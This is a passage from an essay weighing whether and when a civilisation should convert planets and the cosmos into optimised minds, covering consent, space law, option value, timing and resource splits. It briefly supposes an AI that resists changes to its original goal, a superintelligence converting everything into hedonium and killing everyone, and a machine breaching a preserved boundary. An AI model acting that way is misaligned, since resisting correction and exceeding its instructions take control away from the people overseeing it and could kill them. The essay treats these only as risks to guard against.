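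A mind's agreement to its life is evidence that the life is good only if the mind would have been less likely to agree to a bad one. If its designer ensured that it would agree either way, its agreement is not evidence. Human agreement would be just as uninformative if a machine could persuade anyone to agree to anything.

Some defenders of hedonium apply this reasoning to people who refuse. Evolution shaped nearly every animal to cling to life and reproduce, even in misery, and no animal consented to that. These defenders argue that we can only choose between being programmed by nature and being programmed by a machine, so a refusal deserves no more respect than engineered agreement.

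The argument is partly right. If a creature would cling to life however much it suffered, its clinging is weak evidence that its life is good. People accept this about a dog in incurable pain and have a vet put it down even if it struggles. But the vet acts for the dog's sake, whereas conversion would also kill creatures whose lives are going well. Evolution also gave us our love of pleasure, so if an evolved origin discredits our fear of death, it discredits the desire for hedonium too.

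Even if evolved refusals counted for nothing, the civilisation would still lack permission. A surgeon does not have a patient's consent just because the patient is too confused to refuse. Similarly, someone who dismisses a person's refusal as mere programming still lacks her consent, and the constraint against killing her remains.

### Those nobody can ask

Animals can't agree to conversion, but a guardian could speak for them, as guardians do for small children. A guardian could not accept a healthy elephant's death for the benefit of others, but might accept a painless death for an animal whose life contains more suffering than pleasure. Some people think that most wild animals have such lives. Even then, a good guardian would first ask for the animal's life to be improved, since a civilisation able to take planets apart could presumably cure parasitic infections and prevent famines.

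Future people are harder to represent, because the decision affects which of them will exist. Baum and Owe discuss this as a limit on procedural justice, the fairness of how a group makes decisions. A compromise among everyone taking part is fair to them, since nobody has to accept something they object to. But a decision about the whole cosmos would also affect beings far away and in the distant future who can't take part. Baum and Owe think some kind of proxy representation may be the best substitute. They add that the same decision determines whether the future will contain humans or optimised minds, so even a complete consensus among the people in charge could be only partly just.

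Proxies don't solve this, because any rule for allocating their votes already favours an answer. Suppose an assembly has one delegate for future humans and another for future optimised minds. Each delegate represents beings who may exist only if that delegate wins. If votes are allocated by population, the delegate for the optimised minds is certain to win, because there would be more of them. If only those who will exist whatever happens get a vote, neither delegate has one.

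A mind that is never created has no complaint, so designers don't owe it existence. They do have duties to the minds they create, which might reasonably complain about the lives they got. Bostrom and Shulman also think we should prefer to create minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. A civilisation that followed this advice would avoid making minds that wanted the Earth's matter for themselves.

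Extraterrestrial life matters even if the Earth is safe. Baum and Owe compare the inhabitants of other worlds to Indigenous peoples on Earth, many of whom suffered terribly because of settlers, and suggest leaving inhabited places alone. They think it plausible that we would not meet another civilisation until our machines had spread across the cosmos. The machines might by then be far more powerful than anyone they met, so people would need to design them from the start to defer to other civilisations. Baum and Owe are unsure whether people would be generous enough to do so.

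The lifeless planet case therefore depends on good evidence that the planet is lifeless. There is little doubt about Mercury, with its scorched surface, but Jupiter's moon Europa probably has an ocean under kilometres of ice, and searching it for life would take much longer. If the search found only microbes, any objection to destroying them would have to rest on their value rather than on consent, since microbes can't have a view.

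### The law on matter beyond the Earth

Killing everyone on Earth would be a crime under any country's law. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty covers matter beyond Earth. Article I makes the use of space "the province of all mankind", for the benefit of every country, and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. Article II bars countries from appropriating any part of outer space by any means, including claims of sovereignty, use and occupation. Article IX requires states to pay due regard to one another's interests, avoid harmful contamination, and consult before activities that might seriously interfere with those of others.

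The treaty's terms fit the dismantling of planets fairly well, though its drafters were not thinking about that. Nobody can have free access to a planet that no longer exists, and using one up deprives other countries of it more completely than planting a flag would. How the terms apply to sunlight is less clear. Collectors could take light that no country was using, but if they also took the Earth's share, they would kill nearly everything here. They could leave that share alone and give up less than a billionth of the supply.

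For now, the legal dispute is about mining. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract in space. Supporters often compare this to fishing on the high seas, where a crew owns its catch without owning the sea. The comparison gets weaker as companies extract more, because a company that removed a whole planet as ore would own all of it without having claimed the ground.

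A United Nations working group is trying to agree on principles for using resources in space. Its *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) would have states preserve other worlds for future generations, restore the areas they had used as far as practicable, and give due regard to countries that can't yet reach space. The draft puts proposals without general support in a separate part. One would establish that extracting resources is not in itself appropriation, and another would have states avoid destroying a celestial body.

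In July 2025, Freeland and Ahmed's *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* still had square brackets, which mark unsettled wording, around both a phrase that would exclude solar energy and a statement that the principles create no legally binding rights or obligations. The status of extraction remained open in October, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025).

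The group's chair told the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session* in April 2026 that the group hopes to reach consensus by 2027. It held the first of six planned extra meetings on 24 September (Ünüvar 2026, *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*). Under the workplan in UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*, the committee must reach consensus before the General Assembly can adopt the principles. One determined government can therefore hold up the text, much as the one person who refuses could hold up the conversion of the Earth.

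### A million computers in orbit

Companies already want to move large-scale computing into space. On 30 January 2026, SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates radio and satellite communications, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's description of the project as a "first step" towards a civilisation that can harness the Sun's full power. Even if each satellite used a megawatt, all of them together would use less than three parts in a quadrillion of the Sun's output.

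The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026. In *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, Smith (2026) reports that SpaceX must deploy one satellite by November 2033, a tenth of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. Smith also cites a list of nine companies with similar plans, five of which are American and so need the FCC's approval.

Anyone with an interest in the application had about a month after the FCC's notice to comment or petition against it. ABC News' *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026) reports that the American Astronomical Society, the satellite company Viasat and Amazon's Kuiper Systems all asked the FCC to refuse. The society warned that the satellites would be extremely bright and spoil the night sky for scientists and the public. The FCC decided that the project served the public interest and that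 effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its authority. The society replied that the FCC should consider astronomy because no other licensing agency can.

This procedure gave objectors a hearing, but SpaceX didn't need their consent. One country's communications regulator made a decision about a sky that everyone shares, and it did not weigh the objection that affects most people. SpaceX plans to launch these satellites from Earth, so the dispute over extraction doesn't apply to them. A company that built them from lunar rock would need its own government's authorisation under the Outer Space Treaty, and other governments might still deny its right to use the rock.

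## Deciding whether to convert now or wait

A civilisation that has answered every earlier question in favour of conversion, and has permission from everyone who could object, still has to decide when to start. The efficiency argument seems to favour starting at once, since every idle year looks like waste. But dismantling a planet is irreversible, and whoever does it acts on what they happen to believe at the time about consciousness and value.

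### When only one choice can be undone

Economists worked out how to handle such decisions in 1974. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner can build the road later but can't restore the old forest after building it. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain future benefits with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they don't mind taking risks. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, reached the same conclusion about developing wild land. The prospect of learning more adds to the value of preserving the land, and this added value is called option value.

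Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the result in a model with two periods. Let θ stand for whatever people don't know now but will know by the second period. The land will then be worth B(1, θ) if somebody has developed it and B(0, θ) if nobody has. A planner who waits can choose after seeing θ, while a planner who settles the matter today has to choose on averages. The option value is the difference between what the two can expect:

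E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}.

The value of learning the answer before choosing is never negative, because someone who chooses after seeing the answer does at least as well in every case as someone who chose beforehand.

To apply this to conversion, suppose that converting a region pays 100 with probability 0.6 and otherwise nothing, while preserving it pays 50 for certain. Converting now has an expected value of 60, so a planner who looks only at averages converts. A planner who waits to learn which case holds will convert in the good case and preserve in the bad one. If delay destroys a share d of the conversion payoff, waiting is worth

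0.6 × 100(1 − d) + 0.4 × 50 = 80 − 60d.

If delay causes no loss, waiting is worth 80 and the option value is 20. Waiting is better than converting now as long as d is below one third.

According to the OECD's guidance on cost–benefit analysis, option value depends on the decision-maker being uncertain, being unable to undo one of the choices, and having a chance to learn. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, adds that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. If converting a planet were the only way to find out whether computronium feels anything, a civilisation would learn nothing by waiting. But it could probably answer most of the same questions with a machine the size of a building, which would need only a little sunlight and rubble and wouldn't require converting any planet.

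### How the size of the prize affects the decision

In the example, successful conversion is worth only twice as much as preservation. Advocates of conversion usually promise far more, and if they are right, the case for waiting depends on what there is to learn by waiting.

| What conversion might do | Best choice today | Waiting, if delay costs nothing | Waiting wins if d is below |
|---|---|---|---|
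| Pay 100 with probability 0.6, otherwise 0; preservation pays 50 | Convert, 60 | 80 | 1/3 |
| The same, but failure produces suffering worth −100 | Preserve, 50 | 80 | 1/2 |
| Pay a million with probability 1%, otherwise 0; preservation pays 1 | Convert, 10,000 | 10,001 | About 1/10,000 |
| The same, but with ten rival designs, each with a 1% chance of being the right one | Convert with any design, 10,000 | About 100,000 | About 9/10 |

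In the third row, a planner who learns that conversion would fail saves only the one unit the region was already producing. Someone who expects a millionfold gain therefore has little reason to wait for the sake of the region itself, even if the chance of success is low.

The fourth row again supports waiting. If several designs might be right and each would use up the same matter, learning which one to build is worth up to ten times as much as building one at random. The risk of suffering is also a reason to wait. With a 1% chance of a million units of pleasure and a 0.9% chance of a million units of suffering, converting now is worth 1,000 units and waiting is worth about 10,000. So for anyone who takes the largest promised gains seriously, the strongest reason to wait is that they might choose a better output.

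This assumes that a first design would be hard to replace. A computer can run a new program, so choosing the wrong one at first might waste only the time spent running it. The loss would be greater if the first program contained minds with a claim to go on living, or if the builders had made a machine that would resist any attempt to change its original goal. A cautious civilisation would build the hardware long before it created such minds or such a machine.

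### How much value a delay loses

The decision depends on the share of the payoff that delay destroys, rather than the absolute loss, which Bostrom puts at ten trillion lives every second. In the same paper, he calculated that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, because galaxies last for billions of years and 1% of a billion years is ten million. According to the EA Forum's entry on astronomical waste, failing to use the universe's resources for ten years loses perhaps a billionth of the attainable value, whereas a 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same period loses a thousandth, a million times as much.

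Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, gives a more careful estimate. The expansion of space is speeding up, so galaxies keep moving out of reach of even light sent from here. About 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, and we lose roughly three a year, or one part in five billion. A delay of a million years loses 0.02% of them, a hundred million years 2%, a billion years 20% and ten billion years 80%. At that rate, d reaches one third after about two billion years. Ord points out that a year's delay is worth it if it makes spacecraft faster by one part in five billion, or raises the chance of success or the quality of the result by the same proportion. In *The Precipice* (2020), he rejects the idea that receding galaxies call for "a grand strategy of haste".

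These estimates assume that someone will survive to use the galaxies. If the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, waiting n centuries makes d at least 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. This makes the longest wait that keeps d below one third much shorter.

| Risk of extinction per century | Longest wait with d below one third |
|---|---|
| 20% | About 180 years |
| 1% | About 4,000 years |
| 0.1% | About 40,000 years |
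| 0.01% | About 400,000 years |
| None, so that only receding galaxies count | About two billion years |

Bostrom's exchange rate shrinks in the same way. If a civilisation can expect to last only a hundred centuries, a 1% better chance of survival is worth one century of delay, a hundred-thousandth of what he calculated. A civilisation in danger may still do better to wait if it can use the time to reduce the risk. At a constant risk of 1% per century, waiting a thousand years loses about 10% of the expected value. But if people spent that time halving the risk for good, they would roughly double the length of the future they could expect.

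The loss from waiting also depends on what people are delaying. The Sun should keep shining much as it does now for roughly another five billion years, so each year of delay wastes about one part in five billion of its remaining light, which happens to match Ord's figure for galaxies. The rock in a dead planet doesn't run down. Mercury is four and a half billion years old and will last until the dying Sun swallows it. But leaving Mercury alone does waste the sunlight that collectors made from it would have caught, which is nearly all the Sun produces. Once the other planets are in use, leaving the Earth alone wastes very little. If converting it would add 0.06% to their output, waiting a million years to do so would lose about one part in eight million of what the solar system could produce.

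Starlight that nobody collects is lost for good, but a civilisation that regrets building collectors can turn them edge-on to let the light through again. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore supports collecting starlight early, before deciding what to do with most of it. Even so, collecting it may not be urgent. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, while matter spiralling into a black hole can release 5.7% of its mass as energy. For a civilisation that could extract energy that way, the uncollected starlight would be a small loss.

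### Waiting for a colder universe

Some physicists have suggested that waiting could make far more computation possible. Colder computers can erase more bits per joule, and the background radiation that fills space is cooling as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that its temperature will fall from about 3 K today to a floor of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K in 1.4 trillion years. At that temperature, a joule would erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as it does now. Converting the Earth's mass entirely into energy could then power more computation than converting the whole observable universe could today.

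The aestivation hypothesis is a possible answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien civilisations. It is named after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer. On this hypothesis, an early civilisation spreads quickly, takes control of a large region, and then shuts down almost everything until the universe gets colder. Sleepers would not experience the wait, so even a fairly impatient civilisation might accept it. The hypothesis also requires the civilisation to stay united and be able to defend its territory for that long.

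Sandberg and colleagues don't think anyone would wait forever. The universe should cool to about 10⁻⁸ K in about 270 billion years. Below that temperature, quantum tunnelling causes more memory errors than heat does, so further cooling helps less. Starting then would still multiply the yield by about 300 million compared with starting now. If they waited until the universe reached its minimum temperature, a computer that cold would need about a hundred quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing one bit. Ord adds that it may be impossible to build reliable hardware for such temperatures, and treats the figure of 10³⁰ as an upper bound.

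Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, think the argument wrongly assumes that a computer has to dump its entropy into the background radiation. Suppose a civilisation has a hot rock and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and push the unwanted entropy into the cold rock until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends only on how far the two rocks were from equilibrium, not on the temperature of the sky. The present universe is full of things that are out of equilibrium, so a civilisation can compute now without giving up anything later.

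Waiting starts to pay only when a civilisation has taken control of all the matter it can reach and has used up every difference within it. The only difference left to exploit is then the one between that matter and the sky. For an object at temperature T₀ with a constant heat capacity, under a sky at temperature T, the number of bits it can erase is proportional to

T₀/T − 1 − ln(T₀/T).

For an object at 300 K, this is about 94 when the sky is at 3 K and about 992 when the sky is at 0.3 K, so a tenfold drop in the sky's temperature raises the yield slightly more than tenfold. Even then, the civilisation could put off this stage by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large box and using it as another cold rock. Bennett and colleagues conclude that a cooling sky is a reason to take control of as much matter as possible, including matter that seems useless. They warn that their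 model is simple and leaves out much of how the universe's expansion affects radiation.

Their reply looks right about the physics of erasure, though it assumes computers that waste almost nothing, which nobody knows how to build. It removes the prospect of a huge reward for waiting but doesn't add a penalty, since the rock will still be there later. Waiting does waste any temperature difference that runs down unused, and the largest one nearby is between the Sun and the dark sky. So the reply strengthens the case for collecting starlight early but has little bearing on when to convert the planets.

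The aestivation hypothesis gives no reason to take the inhabited Earth. A colder future would make every kilogram more useful by the same factor, so the Earth's share of the total would stay just as small. If a civilisation can burn mass as fuel, the Sun is the main supply, and the Earth would add only three millionths to that. A civilisation prepared to wait 270 billion years could also wait the billion or so until the brightening Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable. Nobody would then be left to displace, unless the civilisation had chosen to protect the Earth's inhabitants.

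### Rivals who do not wait

The calculations so far hold only if the matter is still available after the wait. If there is a chance r that a rival seizes the region during the wait and makes nothing of value from it, waiting is worth 80(1 − r) in the original example, even if delay has no other downside. That falls below 60 once r is more than a quarter. Two civilisations that would both prefer to wait might convert immediately because each expects the other to.

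Carl Shulman answered part of this worry in 2012 on his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium. He imagined two civilisations that start spreading through an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as they can. The Eudaimonians can also spread at close to top speed and start using the resources only when there is nowhere left to expand, so the Locusts need not end up with nearly everything, even though they never stop to make anyone happy.

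Carrying a purpose along would barely slow a probe. A probe that can cross between galaxies and copy itself already needs a vast store of technical knowledge, and instructions about what to do afterwards might add a billionth to it. Since memory is only a small part of a probe's mass, Shulman guessed that they would slow it by about one part in a trillion. After ten billion light-years, the Eudaimonians, who carry these instructions, would trail the Locusts by a hundredth of a light-year. That gap would eventually matter in an endless universe, but the expansion of space limits how far anyone can go, and chance differences in the route would have a far larger effect.

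Shulman notes that a civilisation could instruct its probes to obey orders sent later, so it could settle galaxies before deciding what to use their resources for. If it took a million years to decide, its orders would arrive too late for only the farthest 0.02% of galaxies, by Ord's figures.

The economist Robin Hanson, one of Bennett's co-authors, accepted the logic in a comment but said waiting requires a lot of foresight and self-control. Someone replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find a human with that much patience. Another commenter doubted that settlers could defend what they had taken without devoting all their resources to weapons. If they couldn't, leaving a region idle would invite attack.

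Shulman's plan also uses up more than it might seem, because he expected both sides to burn resources at first to gain speed, in extreme cases dismantling whole solar systems for fuel. A civilisation that wanted to keep its options open would have to limit this, and every limit would give an advantage to a rival without one. The plan works best in places where little of value would be destroyed. But countries and companies in one solar system can see each other's work. Nobody could dismantle Mercury in secret, so an agreement to leave it alone would be easier to check than most treaties.

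### People who cannot wait

Delay also harms people who will die before it ends, so a utilitarian who cares only about people now alive has to weigh speed against safety. In 2003 Bostrom estimated that, on this view, sudden extinction would mainly cut about forty years from each life, a loss comparable to those from poverty and disease, unless new technology was about to make those lives far longer.

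In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom applies the question to artificial intelligence that far surpasses humans. He compares developing it to having risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal, since everyone now alive will die of something without it. On many of his assumptions, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting. He concludes that the best plan is often to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before using it fully. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026) quotes his phrase for this, "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

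A rough calculation shows why someone who counts only people now alive would be so reluctant to wait. About 60 million people die each year, roughly 0.75% of the world's population. If the technology would have saved all of them, such a person should accept a year's delay only if it lowers the chance of a fatal catastrophe by at least about 0.75 percentage points. By Ord's figures, a total utilitarian should accept the same delay for an improvement of one part in five billion, which is nearly forty million times smaller.

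In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the case for acceleration in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom says in the comments on the paper's LessWrong version that he wouldn't argue that the paper's moral stance is correct, only that it may be one part of a more plausible view. A commenter there worries that people will quote the result as a general argument for speed anyway.

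The argument doesn't support hurrying to convert the Earth. It gives weight to people now alive because they could benefit from better medicine and longer lives, and they would get neither if they were converted along with the planet. They don't need Mercury dismantled soon either, since collectors built from asteroids would already give them more power than they could use.

### Whether later deciders would be any wiser

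Fisher notes that postponing a decision gains nothing unless the decision-maker learns something in the meantime. The example so far assumed perfect learning. Suppose instead that the people who decide later reach the right verdict with probability q, whichever case holds, and that they act on whatever verdict they reach. Waiting is then worth 30 + 50q if no value is lost by delaying.

| Chance that the later verdict is right | Value of waiting | Compared with converting now, at 60 |
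|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80 | 20 better |
| 80% | 70 | 10 better |
| 60% | 60 | Equal |
| 50% | 55 | 5 worse |

Waiting does little harm if later deciders have learned nothing and know it, because they can still convert based on the same odds, and the only loss is from the delay itself. The danger is that later deciders will be confident and wrong. Knowledge of physics and of brains will probably improve with time, but it is less obvious that moral judgement will. Over thousands of years, the ideas that prevail might be the ones that spread best, whether or not they are true.

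Several philosophers have nevertheless proposed a long pause for thought. In *The Precipice*, Ord says humanity should first reduce existential risk to a low level and keep it there, then work out what it wants during a period he calls the long reflection, and only then pursue it. He suggests that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* includes a passage in which MacAskill pictures a society with far more intelligence and technology than ours that still puts off moving to the stars for tens of thousands of years. Ord doesn't require complete agreement, but he wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their aims before each bold step that might be irreversible.

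Hanson calls the long reflection "a spectacularly bad idea" in his Overcoming Bias post *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*. He points out that irreversible change is normal, because millions of small choices about work, family and technology push in the same direction and within a few decades add up to changes too hard to undo. Preventing all such change would require controlling ordinary life everywhere, rather than stopping a few exceptional acts as in preventing nuclear war, and that would take a powerful world government. People would also get used to the resulting static world and come to think of it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could block it, and the pause might never end. Hanson also quotes Felix Stocker, who doubts that anyone could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum and asks why a society that had managed ten thousand years of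 collective philosophy would ever want to stop.

In the forum thread *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one reader suggests banning only changes that are irreversible in principle and allowing those that are just very hard to undo. Someone replies that reversibility depends on how much cost and coordination people will accept, so perhaps nothing short of extinction is truly irreversible. Another reader defends the proposal with Bostrom's argument that if someone launched a superintelligence in 2025 with that year's values, and those values turned out to be badly mistaken, the loss could be as great as in any other existential catastrophe. Hanson would rather have an unregulated economy of emulated human minds than a reflection that lasted forever, and he isn't confident that the rules a reflection produced would be better than none.

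Hanson's objection is convincing against a general freeze, but much weaker against a narrow rule that nobody may dismantle a planet until people know more. Families, economies and technologies could still change under such a rule, and enforcing it would mean watching only a few very large objects. The ban could still become permanent out of habit. In the original example, if the chance that it never ends is s and delay has no other downside, waiting is worth 80 − 30s, which is more than converting now is worth as long as s is below two thirds. With a million units at stake and a 1% chance of success, even a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a permanent ban would cancel the gain from waiting, unless people also expected to learn which design to build or how to avoid producing suffering.

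## Dividing resources between conversion and preservation

A civilisation that has finished waiting could leave one region unconverted as a reserve and use the rest. Because the Earth is a tiny part of what is within reach, this looks like an easy way to give supporters of both conversion and preservation nearly all they want.

### A galaxy for people

Bostrom made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence*. He imagined a machine that works out what is objectively right and does it, and supposed that this means maximising the surplus of pleasure over suffering. The machine would turn the accessible universe into hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, killing everyone. Bostrom would rather set aside a small preserve, such as the Milky Way, where humans and animals could thrive for billions of years. A hundred billion other galaxies would still become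 hedonium, so the result would be nearly as good "in fractional terms". He admitted that choosing the preserve means not putting morality above everything else, but he thought it was compatible with giving morality great weight.

Häggström quotes this passage in *Superintelligence odds and ends II* (2014) and objects that the fraction is irrelevant. The choice affects only the Milky Way, so what happens in other galaxies can't make it better or worse. He supposes that 10²⁴ beings would live in the preserve, while hedonium could have supported 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. By the hedonist's own standard, choosing the preserve would then be far worse than any other wrong committed on Earth. He compares the fractional argument to a murderer's excuse that seven billion other people are still alive. Häggström shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and says the fractional argument might tempt him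 too, but he doesn't see how someone who chose the preserve could claim to give morality great weight.

The two ways of counting give very different results, as rough figures show. Suppose that 20 billion galaxies are within reach, each with 10¹¹ stars, and that each star can power 10²⁵ minds, as Bostrom's older estimates allow.

| What the civilisation leaves alone | Minds it gives up | Share of everything within reach |
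|---|---|---|
| The sunlight that reaches the Earth | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻³¹ |
| The Earth's matter, with the other planets in use | 6 × 10²¹ | 3 × 10⁻²⁵ |
| The solar system | 10²⁵ | 5 × 10⁻²² |
| The Milky Way | 10³⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |

Even the reserve that gives up the fewest minds gives up more than half a million for each person now alive. A total utilitarian who is certain of the total view has to count those minds, and Häggström is right that the size of the universe doesn't reduce their number. The fractions in the last column matter to someone who thinks that value levels off as resources grow, someone who divides their credence between theories and gives each the same range of value, and anyone trying to strike a bargain. A reserve is therefore almost no loss only to people who already have some reason to measure the loss as a fraction.

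### The Earth-Cosmos Binary

Baum and Owe develop the idea into the "Earth-Cosmos Binary". People would preserve the Earth and some of its surroundings for humans and other life from Earth, and rearrange the rest of the accessible cosmos to produce as much value as possible. Baum and Owe leave open where the boundary runs, what to maximise outside it, and what to do inside it, so the Binary is a family of proposals.

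The boundary could greatly affect how much matter is left to convert. A civilisation that can burn matter as fuel would give up vastly more of it by keeping both the Sun and the Earth than by keeping the Earth alone and lighting it artificially. In a discussion of *On Eating the Sun*, a commenter is baffled by how casually people talk about taking the Sun apart. The commenter expects that, under any government that respected human rights even a little, most people would want to go on living on Earth in their physical bodies.

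Baum and Owe also describe several variants. If the builders discovered a better technique after converting the nearest region, they would have to decide whether to replace their earlier work. They could leave it in place and use the new technique farther out, producing a series of rings around the Earth. Another variant divides the cosmos like a pie, so that each group of people can pursue its own values in its own slice. In a third, called Indigenous Cosmic Cheese, the converted region has holes in it, like Swiss cheese, around other inhabited or specially valuable places. They also consider regions run according to the values of alien civilisations, in case those turn out to be better than ours.

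The rings are harder to justify than the reserve at the centre, because Nebel's account gives no reason to keep hedonium as such. The slices are useful if people still disagree after long reflection, though someone would have to decide how much each group gets.

Baum and Owe's main argument for the Binary is that neither side gives up much. The converters lose a tiny region, while the preservers lose the chance to spread and perhaps some space missions and astronomy, though people have so far sent only five probes on paths out of the solar system. A dispute over the whole cosmos could also start a war between countries with nuclear weapons, whereas both sides might accept the Binary. It may even be the best outcome rather than a compromise, if preserving the Earth is worth more than optimising it and the reverse is true everywhere else.

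The Binary is also a good hedge against a mistaken theory of value, because the Earth will still be there if the conversion produces nothing of value. It offers poor protection against a machine that doesn't follow its instructions, since, as Baum and Owe point out, a failure might also breach the boundary.

Someone who thinks optimisation always matters more than preservation will reject the Binary, and Baum and Owe concede that they can't refute this view. Others might prefer to mix the two populations, so that optimised minds could help with the Earth's problems and perhaps enjoy having us around, as people enjoy pets. Baum and Owe reply that such minds might enjoy the Earth even more as a wildlife preserve, though they accept that the boundary could be a little blurred. Another problem is that if every plan has some chance of producing infinite value, all plans may be equally valuable.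 This would undermine the case for full conversion as much as the case for the Binary.

### How much people should get

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: people get everything, super-beneficiaries get everything, or super-beneficiaries get 99.99% and people get 0.01%. For a total utilitarian, the split is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be more than 90% as good as giving people everything, because digital minds would make everyone so rich. Even 0.01% of the Sun's output is about two billion times the power humanity uses now.

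A 0.01% share of the planets' mass, however, would be less than a twentieth of the Earth, which makes up 0.22% of that mass. A 0.01% share of output would also be too small to cover the Earth, if taking it would add 0.06% to what the other planets yield. People could keep the whole planet with a 0.01% share only if the division covered several solar systems or counted only energy. An agreement would therefore have to specify which resources the percentage refers to and whether people choose theirs first.

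Shulman and Bostrom think the real difficulty is making such an agreement last. Digital minds would soon outnumber and outpace people, so one idea is to ensure that most of those minds are happy and want to uphold the deal. The rules that protect the human share also have to be fair, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest asking whether we would accept them if they applied to people. If anyone could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a reactor, societies would probably restrict this, perhaps by making parents put down enough money to support each child. Similar limits on copying digital minds therefore need not be a sign of prejudice. Shulman and Bostrom compare the human share to the resources that societies already devote to protecting the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family.

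Their 0.01% is a guess, but Hong arrives at similar numbers by calculation. His view takes the total wellbeing of each group, applies a concave function to it, and adds the results. Let x be the percentage of resources that goes to humans and y the percentage that goes to super-beneficiaries, who are 1,000 times as efficient. With square roots, the quantity to maximise is

√(1000y) + √x, where x + y = 100.

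At the best division, moving a little from one group to the other gains nothing, so the two slopes must be equal:

√1000 / (2√y) = 1 / (2√x).

Squaring both sides and rearranging gives y = 1000x, so humans get 1/1001 of the resources, or about 0.1%. If super-beneficiaries are 10,000 times as efficient, the same steps give humans 0.01%, which matches Shulman and Bostrom's figure.

With logarithms, by contrast, ln(1000y) equals ln 1000 + ln y, so greater efficiency only adds a constant, and the best division is an even split. The table extends the calculation to other curves, with w standing for a group's total wellbeing.

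| How a group's wellbeing counts | Human share if the others are 1,000 times as efficient | Human share if they are 10,000 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|
| w | None | None |
| w to the power 3/4 | A billionth | A trillionth |
| Square root of w | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| w to the power 1/4 | 9% | 4% |
| Logarithm of w | 50% | 50% |
| −1/w | 97% | 99% |

All but the first of these curves give less weight to each further gain, which is the only feature Hong's argument depends on. Yet the shares they support range from a billionth to nearly everything. In the last row, greater efficiency even reduces the super-beneficiaries' share, because they need so few resources to reach a level where further gains hardly count. Hong used the square root because it is simple, so the match with Shulman and Bostrom's guess is weak evidence for either.

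The result also depends on how someone draws the groups. If the super-beneficiaries form ten groups instead of one, the human share under square roots falls from 0.1% to 0.01%. If they form one group and humanity is split into 200 nations, the human share rises to about 17%. Hong suggests drawing groups by the features that explain large differences in wellbeing. That would separate humans from super-beneficiaries, but it might separate nations too, since being born in a rich country rather than a poor one greatly affects how well people live.

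Hong treats populations that contain different groups as incomparable, so splitting a group in two to get a larger share can't count as improving the world. But this also makes a world with only humans incomparable with a world of humans and super-beneficiaries. We can therefore use his theory to divide resources between existing groups, but not to decide whether to create super-beneficiaries.

### Using no more than an eighth

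The proposals so far would convert nearly everything and preserve a little. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, argue for roughly the reverse. As long as economic growth remains exponential, they would limit humanity to one eighth of the solar system's exploitable materials and leave the rest as wilderness. The limit doesn't cover the Sun and may not cover Jupiter, whose gravity could make its material too hard to extract.

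Their reason is prudence rather than reverence for untouched places. An economy that grows by 3.5% a year doubles about every 20 years. It would take about 400 years to use one eighth of the solar system's resources, but only another 60 to use them all, because three more doublings take it from an eighth to a quarter, a half and then the whole. At 2% growth those last three doublings take about 105 years, and at 10% only 22.

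Finding more material hardly helps. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much as the asteroid belt, but using it would add little more than 60 years. Elvis and Milligan chose an eighth as the limit because it leaves time to slow down. They rejected a stricter limit, such as one thirty-second, partly because forecasts five doublings ahead are so unreliable that people would stop believing the warnings. The limit is also generous, since an eighth of the asteroid belt's iron is more than a million times Earth's known iron ore reserves.

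A one-eighth limit requires choosing what to measure. Elvis and Milligan suggest surface area for planets and large moons and mass for most asteroids, with heavier use in one place balanced by lighter use in another. By those measures, using a tenth of the asteroid belt to collect starlight would be within the limit. Dismantling Mercury would also be just within it, since Mercury has 11% of the surface of the three lifeless rocky planets. Dismantling all the other planets would far exceed it.

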